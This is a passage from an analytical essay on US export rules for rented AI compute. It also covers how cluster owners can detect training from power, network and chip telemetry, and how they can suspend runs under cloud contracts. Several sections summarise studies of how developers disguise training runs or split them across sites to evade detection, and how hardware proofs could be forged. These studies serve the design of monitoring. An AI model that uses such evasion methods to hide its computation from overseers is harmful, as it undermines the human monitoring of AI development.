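
An operator can't avoid this simply by spreading machines over several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system. The link can be purely digital. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count those sites together, and whether to keep the machines that serve restricted customers separate from the rest. That separation could be expensive for a large cloud company, which normally moves customers' work to wherever there is room.

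BIS also wants to cover customers that act for somebody else. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the limit applies if an unrestricted customer uses the machines to train models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A French start-up that rents a cluster in Norway and sells a model to a manufacturer in Shenzhen could therefore create a problem for the cluster's owner, which may not know of the manufacturer.

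### What happens when a data centre can't answer

The KYC duty arises from the question of what the seller knows. BIS expects a seller to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and to be able to give it to BIS. The checks have to cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. This gives a data centre that keeps buying chips a strong incentive to provide the information, because a supplier can't safely accept confidential contracts as a reason for withholding it. The incentive is much weaker for a data centre that has all the chips it needs.

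BIS does have some authority over those owners. If a data centre starts to provide prohibited access with chips it already has, BIS treats the change as a "transfer", which needs a licence, as a delivery would. Whoever has the chips is responsible, even a company that had no part in importing them. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt. When a seller ships chips without a licence, it must warn the buyer that a later change of use would need one, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

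The customer therefore informs the data centre, which informs the seller. BIS sees the information only if somebody applies for a licence or BIS investigates. Egan and Heim wanted providers to report to the government, which could then have compared reports from different providers. Under the new rule, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five owners whose sites are not connected. Each owner would be below the limit and could truthfully say so to its supplier. The customer would have 3,500 chips, and nobody would have to add them up. It would struggle to train one large model across five sites, but it could easily use the chips to run finished models or separate experiments.

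BIS collects somewhat more information in five countries where it sees a particular risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Most shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence, whatever the chips are for. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report on the buyer, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Over time, these reports will amount to a partial register of chips in those countries, though BIS didn't present them that way.

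### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre may provide any amount of computing power to restricted customers if they use it only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video or product in an app. The seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. The system must by definition be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and must not generate new content.

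This exception spares Chinese shopping and social media companies a lot of trouble with services that BIS apparently doesn't consider a security risk. But many of these companies also develop language models, which they train on the same accelerators as their recommender systems. An owner that relies on the exception needs some assurance that a customer with 5,000 chips doesn't briefly use a few hundred of them for something else. Online shops also increasingly use generated text and images in their recommendations, so even an honest customer could find it difficult to tell which uses the exception covers.

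### Ninety days for existing customers

Many data centres already had restricted customers above the limit when the rule came out. To continue, their operators must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. The comment period ends only about four weeks before that deadline, so operators will have to apply under a rule that BIS may be about to change.

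The legal basis for this deadline is unclear. If the chips arrived lawfully and the customer stays the same, there is no export or change of use. WilmerHale points out that BIS didn't identify which prohibition a licence would lift. BIS also applied the deadline to data centres that provide "significant" computing power without defining the word, though it presumably means more than 12 million TPP.

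A data centre that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", in the wording that Morrison Foerster quotes. BIS can notify individual companies by letter that they need a licence for specified items. An operator that keeps its Chinese customer might therefore lose its supply of new chips, which would ruin most businesses of this kind within a few years.

### BIS's claim about earlier deals

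The most contentious part of the rule is BIS's claim, in the preamble, that some rentals were already illegal under the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China. BIS says those words always covered shipments to a data centre abroad if a restricted company was the buyer behind the scenes, or if it was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the restriction to report themselves.

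The old test depends on the customer's share of the data centre and the new one on the amount of computing power rented, so they apply to different deals. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 510 of them to a Chinese company, the deal fails the old test because it covers more than half the chips, but it is below the new limit of 12 million TPP. Renting the company 2,000 H100s from a data centre with 100,000 would pass the old test but be well above the new limit.

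Companies had reason to think that renting was allowed. BIS stated in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In guidance published at the end of May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences for chips meant for companies headquartered in China. But "bona fide" operators that otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using or servicing advanced chips, according to the summary of the guidance in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*.

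BIS can reply that the opinions concerned selling a service, while the 2023 restriction concerns shipping hardware for someone's benefit. This argument is fairly convincing where a Chinese company arranged the purchase and let a local firm sign for it, but less so where an independent operator bought chips for its own business and a Chinese customer later took 51%. Morrison Foerster calls the claims "significant but contestable", and lawyers writing in National Law Review mock the idea that the prohibition had always existed.

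A company that reports itself admits to a violation that a court might not recognise. If it stays silent and a court agrees with BIS that there was a violation, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million for an operator that bought $100 million of chips.

### What the threshold is for

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes 758 of them to exceed 12 million. With newer chips the number is lower: 334 B200s, or four of Nvidia's latest GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each. At 16-bit precision, dividing by the bit length gives the limit in operations per second:

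12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion = 7.5 × 10^17

The reporting rule BIS proposed in September 2024 had a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, about 130 times higher. The table also shows a limit from the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The last column is based on 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
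|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of November 2026 | 12 million | 758 | 334 | 10.6 years |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 4.7 years |
| Reporting proposal of 2024 | 1.6 billion | 101,000 | 44,000 | 29 days |

A threshold of 758 H100s is too low to single out the most advanced training runs. A cluster that size needs about a megawatt, and thousands of companies and universities could have good reasons to rent one. BIS's own guidance from May 2025 had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

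A low limit makes more sense if the goal is to deny computing power to a rival state. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, one of the best openly available models of its time. It reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At that rate, 758 chips could do the same work in about five months. A limit of 10^20 operations per second would have let DeepSeek rent enough chips to train V3 in little more than a day, at least in theory.

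BIS's low limit of 12 million TPP is tolerable because it applies only to customers from certain countries. If it applied to everyone, sellers would need licences to supply almost every serious AI company outside the United States. SB 1047 applied to everyone, so its limit had to be much higher.

The rule therefore provides little of the early warning that Egan and Heim wanted. If a British or Emirati company trained the world's most capable model on a rented cluster in Norway, section 744.24 would require a report only if a restricted company was involved. The rule also does not apply to clusters inside the United States, including the large sites where Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export.

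Like the older thresholds, this one is based on speed alone, regardless of how long the chips are used. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it and can perform about 9 × 10^24 operations. One that rents 1,000 for a day exceeds it but can perform only about 3 × 10^22, less than half a percent as many. A limit on total operations would match the risk more closely, but an owner would have to keep a running total for each customer, and a seller couldn't know that total in advance.

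### Does BIS have the authority?

The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has been considering, would settle this by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in the same way as exports, with licences and penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version, S. 3519.

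The bill had not become law when WilmerHale reviewed the new rule on 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but then issued the rule without the bill. Critics can use this against BIS, together with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, because asking Congress for the power makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already had it.

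The strength of the objection depends on what BIS tries to enforce. BIS has a fairly strong case for new shipments, because the licence is for the chips and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it restrict exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. When an operator takes on a new Chinese customer for chips it already has, BIS has to rely on its definition of a transfer, which includes a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country. Applying the definition to this case is a stretch, but the definition is an old one. Without the bill, it is hardest to defend requiring a licence for existing services that have not changed.

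Courts may not settle this question soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from much of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An operator that depends on American chips is also reluctant to sue the agency that licenses those chips.

### Resellers and hidden owners

Even an owner that wants to comply may be unable to identify its customers. A cloud company or reseller that rents computing from the owner may regard its own customer list as a trade secret. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask both who signs the contract and who benefits from the computing.

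Colocation operators, which often know little about their tenants' machines, are in a worse position. In Malaysia, many will have to renegotiate their confidentiality agreements with customers to keep receiving deliveries from their suppliers. In Europe, owners may also have to check whether privacy law lets them share details about the individuals behind a customer.

Checking who owns a customer is a further difficulty. Suppose a start-up has its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company, but a founder who lives in Shanghai owns 60% of it. BIS expects the data centre to find out whether a person in China owns or controls the start-up, even though its headquarters aren't in a restricted country.

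Lawyers already disagree about such cases. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as covering companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as also covering companies owned or controlled by individuals or entities in those countries. Holland & Knight thinks BIS may be reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. The start-up counts towards the 12 million TPP on Jones Day's reading, but probably not on Morrison Foerster's.

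BIS added the question about control because it feared that companies would reorganise or spin off subsidiaries to escape the rule. That fear is reasonable, since setting up a company in Singapore costs very little compared with renting 1,000 accelerators. But a rule with no minimum percentage could lead cautious owners to turn away any customer with a Chinese investor. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal set the minimum at 25%, which an owner could check against a company register.

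### What the checks cost and who loses business

At the rent in Anthropic's original deal with SpaceX, about $5.30 per chip per hour, 758 chips bring in about $35 million a year. If a thorough check of a customer's ownership cost $50,000, an invented but plausible figure, that would be 0.14% of the revenue. This low cost is the best answer to complaints about the burden, especially for the very large customers that Egan and Heim had in mind.

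This is only a partial answer, because small customers also count towards the total. A customer with a single server of eight H100s pays about $370,000 a year at the same rent, and the same check would cost more than 13% of that. Owners will probably use a cheap check for small customers and a thorough one for large customers, as banks do. They can also refuse all restricted customers, which is cheaper still. They then wouldn't have to track the 12 million TPP, but they would still have to find out which customers are restricted.

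Some owners will lose a good deal of business, particularly in Southeast Asia, where companies built data centres largely to serve Chinese demand. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much. The amount will depend on how often BIS grants licences, and BIS hasn't yet had time to establish a record. Supporters of the rule would see at least part of this loss as intended, since the rule is meant to reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers. They argue that if it was right to stop these developers from buying the chips, it makes little sense to let them rent the same chips abroad.

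Opponents reply that the customers will go elsewhere. Some may rent clusters of Chinese-made chips, which would give China's chip industry more revenue and leave the United States with no influence over the customer. Others could rent in the United States, where section 744.24 does not apply. Sanctions on named companies still apply there, but an American owner has no general duty to find out whether its customer has a Chinese parent company. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have created that duty.

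This gap matters less if officials mainly want to be able to intervene. American courts can order an owner in Texas to hand over records, and the government can act against that owner directly, which it can't easily do with an owner in Malaysia. But officials can use these powers only after somebody has noticed the customer.

There is also a case for letting restricted customers rent under supervision. Egan and Heim valued renting because the provider can limit or end it, and a Chinese company that relies on a foreign cloud gives the provider that power. BIS could license such rentals, for example by allowing a certain number of chips on condition that the owner reports the customer's use each month. Many customers would presumably prefer slower chips at home to having the owner report on them to the American government.

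## What an owner can tell about a customer's work

An owner can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer does with the machines, and some rules depend on that use. For example, BIS's exception for recommender systems applies only if customers use the chips for nothing else. The owner can learn a fair amount about the work without opening the customer's files, because it has to power and cool the machines, keep the network running and send a bill.

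### What the owner already measures

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the technical data by how close it comes to the customer's actual work:

- Billing records give the type and number of chips and the hours of use. A customer can hardly falsify these.
- Measurements of the cluster include power draw and the traffic between servers. Providers collect them to keep the machines healthy.
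- Measurements inside each server include how busy the chips are and how fast they read and write memory. Some providers collect these.
- The work itself consists of code, training data and settings. Providers normally can't keep or inspect any of this.

The contract determines how far down this list an owner can go. If the owner runs its own software underneath the customer's, it can read the counters inside the accelerators. If the customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole servers on which it installs all the software, the owner cannot easily read those counters but still controls the network and the power supply.

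Confidential computing wouldn't much reduce what an owner can tell about a customer's work. It keeps the owner from reading code and data, but the owner can still measure how much electricity a server draws. Encrypting the traffic between chips similarly hides the content of each message but not its size, timing or destination.

### How much computation a customer used

The owner can estimate a customer's total with the hardware formula for the size of a training run: number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time, where utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips reach. The bill gives the number of chips and the time, and the chipmaker publishes the peak speed. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s for 90 days and achieves 40%:

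20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The 40% utilisation figure is the least certain part of this estimate. At 25% utilisation the total would be 3.9 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% it would be 7.8 × 10^25. If the owner doesn't estimate utilisation and uses the maximum of 100%, the total is 1.6 × 10^26. From the bill alone, the owner can therefore conclude only that this customer could have passed 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order.

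Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with measurements, such as the chips' counts of the instructions they have carried out. Power draw is a poor guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of arithmetic. The "GPU utilisation" that Nvidia's standard software reports is also a poor guide. It measures the share of time the chip was doing anything at all, so it can be close to 100% while the chip reaches 40% of its peak speed. The owner may also not know which number format the customer uses. If the customer trained with 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, and reached 40% of that peak, its total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

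The estimate also covers everything the customer did with the chips. The same 20,000 chips might have trained one large model or ten small ones, or answered questions from the public, so the total is only an upper limit for any single training run. The owner can still use it to rule customers out. A customer renting 1,000 of these chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, and most customers rent far fewer.

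Now suppose the developer also rents the same amount from a second owner for an ordinary reason, perhaps because neither owner had 40,000 chips free. It uses 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but each owner correctly calculates 6.2 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. If all the computation went into one model, the developer has crossed the threshold and is the only party that knows. If it instead trained a separate model on each cluster, neither model crossed the threshold, and owners who compared their bills would wrongly suspect the developer of crossing it.

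Heim and colleagues propose that owners also look at the rate of computation. The customer in the example computes at 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on each cluster, a rate that would reach 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. A rule could make owners report anyone who rents enough computing power to reach the threshold within six months, even if they leave after three. Both owners would then report this developer, but they would also report many customers who never train a large model.

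### Telling training from inference

To turn an upper limit into an estimate for a training run, the owner has to know which part of the work was training. Training and inference use the same chips differently. Inference passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass to calculate changes to the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. All the chips in a training run go through these steps together, so power use and network traffic rise and fall regularly, while inference depends on user requests that arrive irregularly.

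*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as a research question whether workloads could be reliably sorted into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Heim and colleagues were more hopeful, but their evidence was indirect. The best-known public data came from more than 3,000 jobs on a cluster at MIT, and classifiers built on it could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Researchers in such studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake sent a false report to a regulator.

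Rahman and Tajdari (2026) later tested the question more directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took readings every second from nine counters that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from laptop chips to the B200. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred simple decision trees. For undisguised work, it was at least 99% accurate even on a type of GPU missing from the data used to build it, so an owner might not need a new classifier for each generation of chips.

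In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded how the current changed over five seconds. They ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power dips briefly when the weights are updated, as the chip then spends most of its time waiting for memory.

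An owner can also look at the network. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a system for finding faults on a commercial training platform. Like many cloud companies, the platform's operator didn't know which of a customer's machines were working on which job. The system works that out from records of who sent how much to whom, and when:

1. It groups together chips that exchange data, because chips in different jobs have no reason to communicate.
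2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, since some traffic stays inside a server and never reaches the network.
3. It looks for the burst of traffic with which each training step ends, and so reconstructs the timing of every step to within 0.3%.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to find the rhythm of training in the electricity use of a whole site, which is measured furthest from the chips. The rhythm is around one cycle per second but drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so they adapted a sonar method for tracking a drifting tone. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

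| Study | Measurement | Largest system | What it had to recognise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters | 8 GPUs | Training or anything else | 98.2% correct |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable | 1 GPU | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% correct |
| Jiang and colleagues | Network traffic | 2,880 GPUs | Which chips belong to which training job | 100% correct |
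| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter | Simulated data centre | Training or inference as the main job | At least 96% of training found, with 1% false alarms |

None of these tests used a setup like a cluster of 100,000 chips. Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once, and Gargiulo and Kulp's models had at most 21 billion weights. The platform that Jiang and colleagues studied is real and has hundreds of users, but it only runs training, so their result doesn't show that an owner can tell training from inference by network traffic. Inference also produces traffic between chips when a large model runs across several servers.

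Kimpson and colleagues simulated their data because owners keep measurements from real sites secret. They used a published model of training power and their own model of inference. In their simulated data centre, the main job accounts for 90% of the AI load. At a site shared by several customers, the owner would do better to measure each customer's machines separately, which it can do more easily than an outside inspector.

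Large runs may be easier to recognise than small ones. On a single chip, the regular power fluctuations from training are small, a few watts out of about 370 in one of Kimpson and colleagues' measurements. The deep dips in power occur when thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also did better with several GPUs, because the communication between them gave it more information. But nobody has published a test at the scale of a large training run.

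### Customers who disguise their work

A customer might disguise training as other work. In both studies that tested this on real hardware, the classifiers caught most disguises but did badly on the hardest ones when built without examples of them. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% in the worst case, and Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to 48% for some models. Gargiulo and Kulp brought their rate back to at least 98% with a second check that looked for the moment when the weights change.

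Disguising a training run also makes it more expensive. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried escaped notice in most five-minute recordings, but their method still caught 87% of such runs within a day. With this disguise, the developer needed 93% more computation to get an equally good model, which would add about $1 billion to the cost of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips at the rent in the SpaceX deal. The 93% figure comes from a very small model and could be quite different for a large one. Whatever the amount, the extra computation would appear on the customer's bill and make the customer look larger to the owner.

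An owner can also look for hidden training without guessing how a customer might disguise it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's supply current during the customer's declared work, then flagged any readings that differed from it. The test used one H200 and a tiny model of 168 million weights. The monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training inserted into inference, typically within three seconds.

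The method depends on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of an idle chip, the alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so anyone would have noticed the mistake. Contaminated recordings were more dangerous because the monitor then missed training without any sign of failure. A real customer also changes its software often, and the owner would presumably need new recordings each time.

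### False alarms

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of work that was not training. Suppose an owner applies it to 1,000 customers, ten of whom are training a model. It would flag those ten and about 30 of the others, so three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. But suppose the owner first uses the formula and its billing records to set aside customers who rent too few chips to matter, leaving perhaps 20. The owner should then expect only 0.3 false alarms among the ten who are not training, so this crude first step would remove most of the false alarms.

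Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because each recording is another chance for a mistake. With a 1% error rate per five-minute recording, a site that only runs inference would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from many recordings, which cut false alarms to roughly one site in a thousand per day in their simulation. Their monitor for a single GPU raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 20,000 GPUs monitored separately, the owner would get about 55,000 false alarms a day, so it would have to judge the GPUs in a job together.

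Some innocent work looks like training. A company testing its finished model on a huge set of questions may send them through in regular batches, which makes the site's power use rise and fall much as it does in training. Heim and colleagues suggest that owners ask large customers in advance what they intend to run, compare the power measurements with the answer, and follow up where the two don't match. If an alarm leads only to a question, a false alarm does little harm to an honest customer.

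### Reinforcement learning

A more serious difficulty is that developers have changed how they train models. Besides training them to predict existing text, developers now use a good deal of reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Producing those attempts is inference. According to *Jet-RL* (2026), a paper on making this kind of training faster, developers typically generate the attempts with the same software that serves finished models to users, and this stage uses the most resources. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the practical problems of reinforcement learning, also reports that generating attempts takes up most of the training time. In the training run described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a small group of servers updated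 the weights while a larger group generated answers.

If four in five servers in a reinforcement learning cluster were generating answers, an owner that classified each server separately would label those servers as inference and count only a fifth of the computation as training. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among the kinds of training in their data, so their 98.2% figure is little evidence about this case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

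The resemblance is weaker when the owner looks at the whole cluster. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that users send requests when they like, often in bursts, while in reinforcement learning the developer's software launches the tasks and decides their order. The weights also keep changing during reinforcement learning. In the Mellum2 run, the training servers sent new weights to the other servers after every update. For a model with two trillion weights, that means moving 4 terabytes to each copy of the model each time. Little of the generated text leaves the site. An owner should be able to see these traffic patterns in its network records, but there seems to be no published test of whether it can do so reliably.

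A rule could avoid the problem by counting everything a large customer computes, so that the owner would need only the formula. But officials would then receive reports about customers who had trained nothing, because a popular chatbot can use more than 10^26 operations just by answering questions.

### Training spread over several sites

Developers can now train one model across sites that exchange data much less often than chips in a single cluster do. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) think this could make training harder to detect, whether a developer uses several clusters or many volunteers contribute their own machines.

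If one company owns all the sites, it can add up its own records, but several owners would have to pool theirs. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that this is manageable because few companies can afford to build the data centres, and suggests that the government set up a programme for cloud companies to share information. But the owners are competitors, so swapping details about customers could break antitrust law. They could avoid that by sending their figures to a government office that adds them up.

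Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to detect developers that split their work to avoid a rule. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this method works only if each owner can recognise training on its own machines, so doubts about whether owners can classify workloads also apply to detecting split runs.

Heim and colleagues also replied that if the threshold lies just above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a developer would have to split a run among more than ten owners to keep every share below the threshold. Few owners have clusters large enough to take such a share. This was a good argument in early 2024, but it weakens as training runs grow and the threshold stays fixed. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is three times the old threshold, and the developer in the earlier example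 stayed below it at each site with just two owners, without meaning to.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Measurements can reveal more than whether a customer is training. Customers of the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied withhold from the operator how many machines each job uses and how they divide a model among those machines, but the fault-finding system recovers both from one minute of traffic. The owner could probably also estimate the size of an unreleased model, because the amount of data exchanged at the end of each step depends on the number of weights. That estimate would interest owners that develop their own models, such as SpaceXAI, Google and Amazon.

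Finer measurements may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of models from chips' physical signals, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided up its computation.

Heim and colleagues reply that owners already have much of this data and use it to improve their services, so a rule would mostly govern what they do with it. This is only partly reassuring, because a customer may accept that the owner has records of its network traffic but still object to the owner being legally required to analyse them.

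Owners don't need very detailed data to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari did it with one reading a second, without looking at code, data or weights. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten million readings a second but found that their results barely changed when they kept only one in every 256. A rule could limit how detailed the owner's measurements are, leave the classification to software, and allow only the result to be passed on. It could also bar the owner's own model developers from seeing the records. Heim and colleagues suggest that owners report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would keep most of the information from the government too.

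Power and traffic totals pose little risk to people who use a customer's model, because the totals don't show what anyone typed. A bigger worry is that foreign customers may not want an American owner to report on them to the US government. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they didn't adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues propose that owners report customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments. A French developer might find that easier to accept, but the US government would then depend on France to pass on anything important.

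### What measurements can't show, and what a customer could prove

Even with perfect measurements of power draw and network traffic, an owner couldn't tell what a model had learned. Two runs with the same measurements could produce very different models, one a translation tool and the other able to help design pathogens. The owner also can't see which data the customer used, whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities, or how the model did on those tests. This matters for rules that depend on such facts, such as Biden's executive order, which set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

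The owner could find out by reading the customer's files, but Heim and colleagues consider that unacceptable. They hope that confidential computing will let customers prove particular facts instead. To prove a test result, for example, a customer might proceed as follows:

1. The customer and whoever is checking agree on a test program and record its cryptographic fingerprint.
2. The customer runs the program on its model inside the protected part of the hardware.
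3. The hardware signs a statement with the fingerprints of the program and the model, along with the score.
4. The checker verifies the signature and learns the score, but never sees the weights.

A customer could use much the same method to prove that it trained a model on a particular dataset. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Proofs about training were less developed than proofs about tests, and one proposed method still required the developer to show sensitive data to the checker.

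A valid proof may also establish less than a regulator wants. A fingerprint shows that the customer used a certain file, but someone still has to look at the file to know whether it contains pathogen genomes. A signed score shows that the model passed a test, which may have been easy. The regulator must also check that the customer released the same model it tested, for instance by comparing fingerprints.

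Proving that a certain kind of training never happened is harder than proving that it did. To show that a model was never trained on pathogen data, for example, a developer would have to account for all the computation that went into the model, because any gap could include that training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an early-stage design called FlexHEG that might do this by having secure hardware keep track of each accelerator's work.

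Someone with physical access to a server might extract the chips' secrets and forge such a proof. A customer who rents a cluster might want to do this but usually lacks physical access, and the owner can check that the signature comes from one of its own machines. A developer that owns its cluster has both physical access and a reason to forge the proof. Meta would be in this position at its Prometheus cluster, so a regulator there would need its own inspectors or meters.

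## Refusing customers and stopping training runs

An owner that suspects a customer of breaking a rule can ask for an explanation. If the explanation is poor, the owner can deny the customer access to the machines, either on its own judgement or on officials' orders. Owners are already physically able to do this, but their contracts don't always allow it, and lawmakers haven't settled who should decide.

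### From refusal to a power cut

The simplest step is to decline a customer before signing a contract, when there is no run to interrupt. Once a run is under way, the owner has several ways to slow or stop it:

| Measure | Effect on the run | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Take back some of the chips | Stops, then restarts from a checkpoint on fewer chips | None, if they use other servers |
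| Limit the chips' power | Continues more slowly | None, if they use other servers |
| Suspend the account | Virtual machines may stop at once, but a job on whole rented servers may continue until the owner stops those too | Little, unless they depend on the suspended customer's services |
| Cut the outside connection | Can continue if the data and code are on site | Little, if each customer has its own link |
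| Cut the internal network | Stops almost at once, because the chips can't exchange results | Some, if they share switches |
| Switch off the power | Stops at once and loses all work since the last checkpoint | Everyone on the same circuit or cooling system loses service |

If an owner takes back a quarter of the chips halfway through a 90-day run, the remaining 45 days of work take 60. Limiting the power of even a few chips slows the whole job, because a cluster runs only as fast as its slowest chip. Cutting the cluster's outside connection works well against a thief or an agent attacking other companies, but it is a poor way to stop training.

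When a training run is stopped, the developer usually loses more from the delay than from the lost work. For a run on 100,000 chips with a checkpoint every three hours, a sudden stop wastes at most about $1.6 million at the rent in the original SpaceX deal. Each day the run stays stopped wastes another $12.7 million. With a few minutes' warning, the developer could save a checkpoint first and lose almost nothing except time.

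However, the latest checkpoint may be unusable. In an example from The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes*, a run stops on day six, but the last checkpoint the team can open is from day four. The team then has to redo two days of training and find new servers, and a cloud company may have fewer chips free at one site than it allows the customer to request.

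If a cluster owner stops a training run, a developer with its own copies of the checkpoints can eventually continue elsewhere, so the owner has only delayed the run. If the only copies are on the owner's disks, the owner can end the run permanently by denying access to them.

Cluster owners can't easily stop one training run without disrupting the customer's other work. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a provider could not yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Anthropic trains models and serves its customers on the same pool of machines, so an owner that suspended Anthropic's whole account might also cut off people who use Claude at work.

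### What owners have reserved in their contracts

The standard terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, give it wide discretion to suspend or drop customers. It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party", or could harm other customers, expose someone to liability or be fraudulent. It may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or at once to comply with the law or a government request. If AWS thinks a customer's content breaks the law, it gives the customer two business days to remove it before acting itself.

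A suspended AWS customer still owes the fees it incurs and can't claim lost profits. Customers have 30 days to retrieve their data after an ordinary termination. AWS does not promise this period to customers it cuts off for cause or at a government's request, so a developer without its own copies of the checkpoints could lose the entire run.

Large developers can negotiate very different terms, as CoreWeave's documents show. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* lets CoreWeave act against any use it decides is covered, even if the policy doesn't mention that use. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave suspend service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, to protect its network and hardware, or when a court or government requires it.

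CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is much stricter. CoreWeave may suspend service only if:

- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it;
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand;
- the two companies have agreed on an outage, for example for maintenance;
- an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a war or a power failure, prevents it from providing the service;
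- OpenAI fails to pay undisputed fees;
- OpenAI asks for a suspension.

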